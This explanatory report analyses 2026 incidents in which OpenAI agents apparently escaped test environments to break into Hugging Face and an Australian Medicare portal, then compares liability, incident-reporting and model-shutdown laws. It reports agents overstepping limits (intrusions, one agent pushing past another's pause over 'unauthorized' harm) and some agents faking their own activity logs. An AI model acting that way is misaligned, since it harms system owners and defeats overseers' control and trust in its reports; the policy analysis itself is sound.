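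| Date | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| It begins | About 10 July 2026, when agents start using other people's Hugging Face credentials | 19 June 2026, Australian time |
| The developer or victim finds out | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI learns of its own role on 20 July | OpenAI by 12 August; Services Australia on 11 September |
| A government learns of it | From 16 July, when Hugging Face makes the attack public | 10 September, when the email arrives, though nobody sees it until the next day |
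| The government acts | California sues on 16 November; members of Congress had introduced a bill on 23 July | Services Australia starts checking the flaw on 14 September |
| Protection is in place | Hugging Face has revoked the stolen credentials by 20 July; OpenAI starts stopping the tests on 19 July | Repairs are under way by 14 September |

Hugging Face detected its intruders within a week, so it could start defending itself before it had identified them. Services Australia relied entirely on the intruder's developer to tell it about the intrusion.

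### The official inquiry

On 24 September Albanese announced an urgent review of whether the government's processes could cope with AI-related cyber incidents. The prime minister's department leads the taskforce, which includes ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. These agencies know the systems and can move quickly, but several are also reviewing their own part in the delay.

Parliament provides a more independent check. The government referred the incident to a joint committee on AI, which questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon apologised and described new internal measures against rogue agents. The emails that provide the best evidence about the government's own delay were also published because a senator had asked for them.

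The Department of Home Affairs ordered agencies to take stock of their old computer systems. This is a sensible response to the weaknesses the models found, whatever the outcome of the inquiry. OpenAI offered the affected agencies technical help and credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence, but, as with Anthropic's credits, somebody at each agency still has to find time for the repairs. The government is also considering compulsory reporting of breaches as part of AI laws planned from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

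### Who is responsible when nobody gave the order

Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. By early October, no authority had found the access unlawful.

Computer-crime laws usually require intent. One of the main offences in Australia's Criminal Code applies to a person who intentionally causes access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI says it asked for statistics and never authorised the model to go further. This offence is a poor fit unless investigators find an employee who knew what the model was doing and let it continue. It also covers only data behind some form of access control, so it matters whether The Record was right about guest access.

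During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. If a human hacker had written the first message and carried on, a prosecutor would use it as evidence that the hacker knew the attack was unauthorized. But a court cannot punish a model, and OpenAI's staff had not read the message at the time, so it is hard to attribute the agent's knowledge to them.

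Staff who have read such messages and then restart the same model with the same access can no longer say that its behaviour surprised them. The warning signs of May and July therefore matter to any case against OpenAI, even though they don't show that anyone wanted an attack.

Civil law is a better fit because a negligence claim does not require intent. The plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. California takes this approach by alleging that the attack was "foreseeable", and it has some good evidence. OpenAI was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards, a team had seen an agent reach the internet in May, and the tests resumed after the outage in July.

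OpenAI can argue that it had isolated the agents, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and could not have predicted how hundreds of agents would combine new flaws. That is a fair point about the details of the attack, but it is less persuasive about the general danger, because an agent with hacking skills had already escaped its restrictions. A court may need to decide how precisely a developer must foresee an attack before the developer has a duty to prevent it.

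The Australian claim would be weaker on foreseeability. The Medicare intrusion happened about three weeks after the first known signs, during a research task with no obvious connection to hacking. OpenAI might reasonably have expected the model to look up statistics and stop if it could not find them. Any similar intrusion after July would be much harder to excuse.

The victims' systems also had security weaknesses. The Victorian system had an exposed access key, and the Medicare server would run commands from someone without an account. Poor security could affect how much compensation a victim receives, though it does not amount to permission. Agencies should fix such weaknesses without waiting for the courts to decide who was at fault.

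In these two cases the choice of defendant is fairly simple, since OpenAI built the models, set the tasks, ran the agents and decided which safeguards to use. The choice would be harder if a customer gave an agent a harmless task, a second company hosted the agent and it broke into a third company's server, because the customer might know nothing about security and the developer might not know what the task was.

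One solution would be to make whoever runs an agent liable for its intrusions regardless of intent. The operator can usually watch the agent and shut it down, and victims would not have to prove what anyone knew. But OpenAI found the Australian intrusions by searching its own records, and a company that was automatically liable for every intrusion it found might search less carefully. A law could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep and review records and lowering penalties for those who report quickly.

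Compensation alone would not have given OpenAI much reason to be careful in the Medicare case. If the model took no personal records, the main losses were staff time and public trust, and the compensation would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. A penalty for late reporting would not depend on how much damage the agent happened to do.

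## Laws for reporting incidents and shutting models down

California and the EU already have the kind of reporting duty that Australia is considering, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Several proposals would go further and let a government order a company to switch off a model.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Like New York's RAISE Act, it covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that trains more efficiently can stay below the calculation threshold, however capable its model is.

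Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term in nearly the same way. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, an incident counts if tampering with a model's weights, or losing control of the model, leads to death or injury. It also counts if a catastrophe happens, meaning more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or damage exceeds $1 billion, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe. Developers will usually not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage.

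The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, because serious harm to one person's health or property can be enough. It requires a report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
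|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, a catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Nearly the same | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
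| The clock starts when | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Who is told | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
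| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The fines, which O'Melveny describes for California and IRMI for New York, are small relative to the developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

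The Hugging Face attack was the first prominent test of SB 53, and the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

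SB 53's exclusion for evaluations may not have applied. It covers deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and California could have argued that this was reportable deception. The state would also have had to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

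The emergency office replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since an office that received reports of every minor breach would struggle to pick out the serious ones. But a law that leaves out the Hugging Face attack, and similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta, will give little early warning. OpenAI itself now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

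California sued OpenAI in November under older laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. A court could use them to make OpenAI change how it tests models, but only long after the attack.

### The Australian dates under each deadline

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August at the latest, and it emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. If the intrusion had counted as an incident under all of these rules, and each clock had started on 12 August, the email would have come 29 days after the clocks started.

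| Rule | Report due | Days earlier than the email | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | 69 |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 | 59 |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | 57 |
| Either state's 24-hour rule, if lives had been at risk | 13 August | 28 | 55 |

None of these deadlines affects the first 54 days, when nobody had noticed the intrusion. Even an immediate report on 12 August would have left 65% of the delay.

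When the reporting period starts matters almost as much as how long it lasts. Under SB 53, a company that finishes its investigation before reporting, as OpenAI did, might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until the investigation ended. If the period had started on 10 September, the report would have been due on 25 September, the day after Australia's prime minister told the public about the incident. New York's law leaves less room for this argument because its deadline also runs from when the developer has grounds to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

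Neither state expects a developer to finish investigating before it reports. SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, provides for a report with the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could write this in an afternoon and can amend it later.

A reporting law could indirectly shorten the time that incidents go unnoticed if it covered near misses. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. Under a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due in the first half of June, before the Medicare intrusion on 19 June and the Hugging Face attack in July. California's emergency office could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything, but it could have asked what else the agents had reached. However, a busy developer may have many small escapes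 to report, and officials would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

Regular searches of a developer's own records would help more directly. Information Age reported that OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, too many for people to search by hand. Both states already require large developers to submit, every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Legislators could also require developers to search for unauthorised access to other people's systems, which would catch intrusions too small to count as catastrophic.

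None of these rules would have required a report to Australia. The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the American laws would not have applied. The EU's rules might not have covered an unreleased model, and the victim was outside the EU.

Even if the incident had qualified, the laws would not have ensured that a foreign victim learned of it. California may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to foreign governments, and the reporting section does not require the developer to tell the victim. For a report of the Medicare intrusion to reach the Australian government, California officials would have had to choose to share it with the federal government, which would then have had to choose to share it with Australia. New York may share reports with "other governmental entities",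 which may be broad enough to include foreign governments, but sharing is optional.

The public would learn even less, because California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. California will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. These totals could reveal a trend, but they would come too late for an organisation that needs to check its server for the same intruder. A duty to tell the owner of the affected system directly would fix this without making the report public.

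### Proposals for switching models off

Two years earlier, California nearly required frontier developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made them maintain this kill switch and undergo annual outside audits. Eight members of Congress called the dangers it addressed "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the audits and the kill switch.

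On 18 November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended a shutdown power after all. The plan, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would widen incident reporting and require verified procedures for containing and shutting down models. In an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

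In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Its proposals for a planned AI bill, summarised in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, would require companies to report serious incidents. During a crisis, ministers could demand information from the companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. The centre modelled its proposals on British plans for biological threats and wanted regular exercises that included the leading AI companies.

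The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a narrower power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRound, the amendment would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI backed it, but the government had not approved it by May.

By 13 October the bill was in the House of Lords. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called an attack like Australia's "likely, if not inevitable" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was also looking at how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. This could fill the gap that SB 53 leaves, but Narayan's pledges did not include a power to shut models down.

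The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, has the most detailed design. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power. They would have to report incidents within 15 days and be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. Fines would be far higher than the states', at up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, said in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that he wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

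In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the threat justifying a suspension would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control. An outside evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

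A dash in the table marks a point that the published proposal or summary leaves open.

| | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK amendment | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | California's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An acute AI incident | Catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or life | A listed incident has occurred, such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent threat to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | An emergency |
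| Standard of proof | – | – | None beyond the Secretary's own finding | Enough to persuade a judge | – |
| Who decides | The government | The Secretary of State | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | A federal judge | The state |
| What can be ordered | Handing over information, following directions, restricting access | Turning off data centres or AI systems | Anything from suspending accounts to a full shutdown | Suspending release or use | Immediate shutdown |
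| Appeal | – | High Court | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | The judge rules before any suspension | – |
| Testing | Regular exercises with AI companies | Drills for data-centre operators | Checks after an order, but no drills | – | Verified shutdown procedures |

### Whether the trigger can be met in time

Most of the cases from 2026 would not have met Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face or in the Australian systems, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A judge might have imagined a worse outcome, but Commerce would have had to show, while the agents were still running, that it was imminent.

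The Binance theft exceeded $1 billion several times over. But the thieves seem to have needed AI only because one of Binance's own tools gave them a way in, so suspending a frontier model might not have stopped them. The amount of damage is therefore a poor guide to whether suspending a model would help.

The process is also far too slow for an attack already under way, though it may be fast enough for a danger that testers find in a model before its release. The evaluator's 72 hours alone are more than 13 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest cyber range, and Commerce would then have to prepare its case.

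The Kill Switch Act requires that an incident "has occurred", so officials could not use it on the basis of test results alone. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more preventive than the text of the bill. However, one listed incident, a loss of control, does not require damage. If a model tampered with its own monitoring, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

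That definition is also very broad. It covers a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe a programming agent that cheats to make its code pass a check. But the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when OpenAI's agents escaped theirs. The bill does not define structured testing, though, so OpenAI could answer that the agents were still taking a test. Congress could settle this by adding that the exclusion ends once a model reaches somebody else's system.

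Even a perfect definition would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint. It ended before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, so officials would not have known which company to order to act. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's power to demand information would have been more useful at that point, because a government could have asked every large developer to check whether the agents were theirs.

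The proof required for a shutdown order should depend on how much loss the order would cause. Suppose a shutdown has a chance p of preventing a serious harm of size H, and would cause a loss of C. Ordering it is worthwhile on average if pH is greater than C, so p must be greater than C/H.

Suppose H is $1 billion and suspending a widely used model costs $50 million a day. A one-day suspension makes sense if the chance is above 5%, and a three-day suspension if it is above 15%. An 18-day suspension, the length of the American export order in June, would need a chance above 90%. These figures are invented, and deaths are hard to price, but the calculation shows why using one standard of proof for every order works badly. A standard strict enough for a long shutdown would also block short ones that were justified.

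A better trigger would therefore get harder to meet as time passed. An official could suspend a model for a day on credible evidence, then have to convince a judge to extend the order. Similarly, an American federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days. Anthropic's draft could use these orders, but the government would still have to prove an imminent catastrophe at the start, when it knew least.

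### Models that run in another country

Andrea Miotti, the founder of Control AI, argued that Britain is not truly sovereign on AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil. The amendment would give the government that power over British data centres. But the Medicare intruder ran on OpenAI's computers in America, so Australia could not have used a similar law against it. Australia could only have disconnected its own server, blocked the traffic or asked OpenAI and the US government for help.

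Turning off a local data centre may not stop a model either, since its developer can run copies elsewhere. It could also cut off the centre's other customers, perhaps including the essential services the amendment is meant to protect. An order to stop one model would do less damage, but the data-centre operator might not know which machines were running it.

Governments can influence foreign companies that want to sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. That power protects European customers rather than foreign victims, and taking a model off sale does not stop the developer from using it internally. The Kill Switch Act could apply to a foreign company with enough AI revenue, but a company with no staff or property in the United States could ignore the fines.

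None of these powers could recall an open-weight model. The Kill Switch Act only tells officials to consider how a company distributes its weights when they decide which systems to cover.

### Abuse, and other objections

In July, Stan (2026) pointed out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. This was a practical worry because some observers already suspected that the June export order was meant to punish Anthropic. A future administration could have other enemies, so protection against misuse has to come from the law rather than from trust in whoever holds office.

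The Kill Switch Act has some safeguards. An order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. But the order stays in force in the meantime, silence counts as a refusal, and the Secretary is reviewing their own order. A federal appeals court can review the order later. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for the report to Congress, so a company might lose weeks of business before anyone independent looks at the evidence.

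Ordinary users have even less protection, because the bill lets the company appeal an order but not the user. An order could make a company suspend an account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or merely the company's terms of service. People use AI models to research and write about politics, so an official could misuse this power against critics. The Secretary would first have to find that a covered incident had occurred, but the bill defines loss of control loosely enough to make that easy. Congress could limit suspensions to accounts connected with the incident and let their owners appeal.

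Anthropic's draft protects companies better, because a judge must approve the suspension first. It would also bar every other department and official from suspending a model. If that covers export orders, the government could not repeat what it did to Anthropic in June. Anthropic would benefit from this bar and from the draft's threshold for suspension, which officials could seldom meet. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Requiring a judge's approval is a good safeguard and could be combined with a lower threshold for short orders.

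Lawmakers who opposed SB 1047 also argued that states should leave regulation to the federal government. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto the bill, still thinks federal regulation would be better. Complying with different state rules does take more work, and Wiley notes that New York's law conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. California and New York can partly address this by accepting compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, but Congress has yet to pass one.

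Smaller companies worry about cost. TechRound expects that emergency powers would push start-ups to build stronger oversight much earlier in their development. The Kill Switch Act avoids most of this cost by exempting companies with less than $500 million in AI revenue. But an exempt company can still run a powerful open model, and its agents could break into a hospital as easily as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face.

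Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, supports shutdown powers but thinks they should be a last resort. He argues that if a system has to be switched off entirely, its operators have already missed the warning signs. OpenAI missed such signs in May and July. Kairinos sells the monitoring he recommends, but the Australian dates support his argument, because better monitoring could have saved more time than a faster report. Shutdown powers are still useful when monitoring catches a problem late.

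A shutdown power will be useful only if it works the first time. The UK amendment would make data-centre operators install equipment that can carry out a shutdown order and practise using it. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the technical means to shut a model down, but inspectors would not check whether a shutdown had worked until after the government had ordered one. A rehearsal could expose problems such as a forgotten copy of the model or a manager who lacked the authority to stop it. It would also show which hospitals and ministries depended on the model, while there was still time to arrange a substitute.

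## Emergency plans written in advance: China, international criteria and capability planning

Emergency preparedness includes rehearsing a shutdown and deciding in advance who leads, whom to call and when to act. China was the first country to include AI in its national emergency plan. Researchers elsewhere have worked on two questions that such a plan leaves open, namely when one country's incident should involve others and what a government should prepare when nobody can predict the emergency.

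### China's emergency system

China released a revised National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. The plan lists "artificial intelligence security", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that call for monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). That month the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, discussed AI under "public security", together with disaster prevention, food safety and cybersecurity, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. In April President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

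The plan's definition of an emergency is less specific about AI. In the text printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), emergencies are natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents or threats to social security such as terrorism. Accidents include nuclear accidents, fires and failures of network and data security, but AI is not on the list. Under the plan, the types can overlap, and officials should analyse each case. Officials who spotted a dangerous AI agent would therefore still have to decide which type of emergency it was.

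China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Officials have used this sequence for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, applied it to generative AI services in September 2025.

TC260's guidance has four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, including data leaks, cyber-attacks and tampering with a model. The severity level depends partly on the importance of the affected service and its data, and on the business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guidance also recommends that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and in real time.

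TC260 wrote this document mainly for the ordinary failures of public AI services. The document does not explicitly address the risks of frontier models, though AI Safety in China thought the document's communication channels could eventually help in a catastrophe. It lists an AI that shares hacking techniques as an example of a content violation. A chatbot that gives one harmful answer about hacking could therefore start in the same category as a model that can teach a novice to run a whole intrusion, and an appropriate response would depend on someone assigning the correct severity level.

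Zhang and colleagues want to strengthen the first two phases with frontier safety policies, which many leading developers already have. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities, says how it will test for them, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. For example, a developer might commit to restricting access to a model and telling the regulator if the model can complete a cyber intrusion without human help.

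The proposal builds on China's registration system. Developers of public generative AI services must already submit documents and pass an assessment covering 31 risks, mostly related to content, discrimination, fair business practices and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety policy to the documents and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The policy would have to set thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the developer chooses its safeguards before it needs them.

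Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds help only with dangers that somebody has thought to test for, and that companies would partly be checking themselves. Voluntary promises have a poor record. Three Chinese companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none had by December 2025. Eight of the summit's 20 signatories had not published one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this record as a reason to make the policies compulsory.

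A compulsory policy tied to registration would miss some of the most dangerous models, because developers register only the services they offer to the public. China would need a separate duty to cover unreleased models, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

The best public evidence of how the system works in practice is China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw could take unauthorised actions if someone misled it or set it up badly. In March the national cyber response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations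 to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they saw any.

The regulators could not recall software that anyone could download, but they could tell state-controlled organisations to stop using it. They did this within weeks and before any disaster, which is good evidence that early warning works in China, at least for a visible product. It reveals little about response and rescue, because there was no emergency. Chinese officials have since paid more attention to severe risks. In September 2026 the AI regulator flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, and TC260 issued a third version of its AI safety framework, according to AI Safety in China.

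### When to involve other countries

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when a domestic incident should become an international matter, which a national plan does not settle. Assessors apply the criteria in a fixed order, then escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. Escalating means mobilising an international response, issuing an alert means sharing information or offering help, and discarding means leaving the incident to the country or company concerned.

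Suppose a Canadian company sells an AI agent that cleans up hospital booking systems. After an update, the agent mistakes 9,000 real appointments at a Norwegian hospital for duplicates and deletes them. Staff restore them from a backup within two days, and no patient is harmed. The agent had done the same at a Norwegian clinic three weeks earlier. Hospitals in eleven other countries are now installing the update.

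| Step | Question | If yes | The booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | Continue | Yes, the agent's logs show the deletions |
| 2 | Is the incident in scope? | Continue | Yes, because the criteria exclude no field |
| 3 | Has AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have the weights of a dangerous model escaped, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Escalate at once | No |
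| 4 | Does a recent incident share the same cause? | Assess them together | Yes, the one at the clinic |
| 5 | Is any type of harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | No, the combined harm is only substantial |
| 6 | Does the spread across borders require an international response? | Escalate or alert | Yes, so escalate |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | Escalate | Not reached |
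| 8 | Was this a near miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | Alert | Not reached |

At step 4, the time allowed between incidents depends on what they share. It is about 30 days for a technical cause such as the same model or software, 60 days for similar ways of using AI, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, because patterns across companies take longer to notice. The clinic's incident was 21 days earlier and involved the same agent, so it counts.

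Step 5 rates harm as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. Only the top two levels lead to escalation, and the booking agent's case is rated in one of them, so it goes on to step 6. Confirmed harm in two countries would be enough to meet the test in step 6, but so far only Norway has reported any. The assessors therefore ask whether the harm is still spreading, whether it can cross borders and whether stopping it requires action abroad. The answer to all three is yes, and the action abroad is needed because the Canadian company has to withdraw the update.

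Small changes to the story would change the result. If the company's Norwegian office could withdraw the update everywhere, containing it would require no foreign help, and the assessors would issue an alert because the hospital can recover its bookings. If the company had withdrawn the update before the assessment, the assessors would discard the case unless the harm avoided would have been severe. If the company could not confirm that it could stop the agent, the assessors would escalate at step 3 without waiting for more damage.

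Assessors seldom know on the first day whether harm is permanent. Gomez and colleagues rate how permanent it is with a number, D, which runs from 0 if everything can be restored to 1 if nothing can. They want assessors to start with the highest value that fits the first reports and lower it later. Until the hospital has tested its backup, D for the deleted bookings would be 1. Starting high will cause false alarms, but a government that starts with the lowest value may lose the chance to act.

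The researchers tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, including the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, and two led to alerts. The researchers discarded the other three, including the reported use of AI to choose military targets, which they considered a military matter even though their criteria exclude no field. They estimated the harm in that case at the highest level and suggested that there might need to be a way to refer such cases to another body.

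The severity scale also worked badly for psychological harm. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but the case did not reach "severe" in any category and led to escalation only because it crossed borders. The test used only ten cases, which the researchers chose and judged themselves, so it is more useful for finding such problems than for estimating how often the criteria give the right result.

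The criteria are harder to apply to OpenAI's agents. On its own, the Medicare intrusion would probably have led to an alert at most, since it affected one country, had stopped spreading and did little lasting damage. But the Hugging Face attack came three weeks later and also involved OpenAI agents entering other people's systems during training or testing. Assessors could have grouped the two incidents under the 60-day rule and escalated them, because together they had victims in Australia and the United States.

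Nobody could have done that in July, because nobody is known to have noticed the first intrusion by then. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in the data for nearly all their test cases, usually because a developer held the missing records. They point out that developers tend to see a danger first and have the least reason to report it. Most patterns across companies would be visible only to a central body that received reports from all of them. Their paper doesn't specify which institution that should be, so a government that decided to escalate would still need to know which one to contact.

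### Planning without ranking risks

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by ranking risks by likelihood and damage. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rejects this method for AI because experts' estimates of when powerful AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude and new abilities can appear abruptly. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years, so an unfamiliar danger can be left out because officials misjudged its likelihood.

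It is easier to say what a response would require than how likely an emergency is. For example, a government can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally make the cloud company switch the computers off. The answers are the same whether the chance of this happening next year is 1% or 10%.

The method starts with a wide range of scenarios in four classes: cyber-attacks, biological threats, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Planners vary three yes-or-no features within each class. For cyber-attacks, these are whether somebody intended the outcome, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without a person's approval. This gives eight combinations, and planners write a scenario for each.

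The 2025 espionage campaign was deliberate, used one company's model and had people approving the main steps. The Hugging Face attack also involved one company's models, but nobody intended it and the agents acted alone. These cases cover two of the eight possible combinations of these features. A planner who worked only from recent news might never write scenarios for the other six, such as an accident caused by a widely available agent whose user approves every step without reading it. American planners made a similar mistake in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

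The choice of features can still leave gaps. None of the three features for cyber-attacks covers whether the model runs in another country, a factor that greatly affected what Australia could do about the Medicare intrusion.

Planners then list capabilities, each of which combines an action with something to act on, such as cutting off access to a model that is in use. They judge every capability against every scenario, starting with three yes-or-no tests, which the paper calls gates:

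- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable:** a competent government could use it in time without having prepared specifically for it.
- **Necessary:** the response would fail without it, because nothing else could replace it.

They also rate effectiveness (E) and externalities (X) from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from negligible to major. Externalities, the harm the response itself causes, run from ordinary expense and effort to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger.

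A government can then apply different rules to the same ratings. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies and is rated at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for externalities. The ratings below, for cutting off access to a model, are invented.

| Scenario | Applicable | E | X | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies use a model hosted by one company | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
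| Criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers | No | – | – | No |
| A company's agent breaks into a ministry during a test | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| An agent that many hospitals rely on starts deleting records | Yes | 3 | 3 | No |

The capability scores 2 out of 4. In the hospital case it would stop the deletions but also deprive patients elsewhere of a service they need. Under a stricter rule that counts only major effects, with the same limit on outside harm, it would score 1 out of 4. The Deployable gate is used to decide whether the government has to prepare the capability beforehand, and doesn't affect either score.

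No scenario has a probability attached, but the choice of scenarios still acts as a hidden weighting, as Mengesha and colleagues admit. If planners added two more scenarios much like the first, the score would rise from 2 out of 4 to 4 out of 6, although the capability would be no better. Covering all eight combinations limits this problem and makes the choice visible to others.

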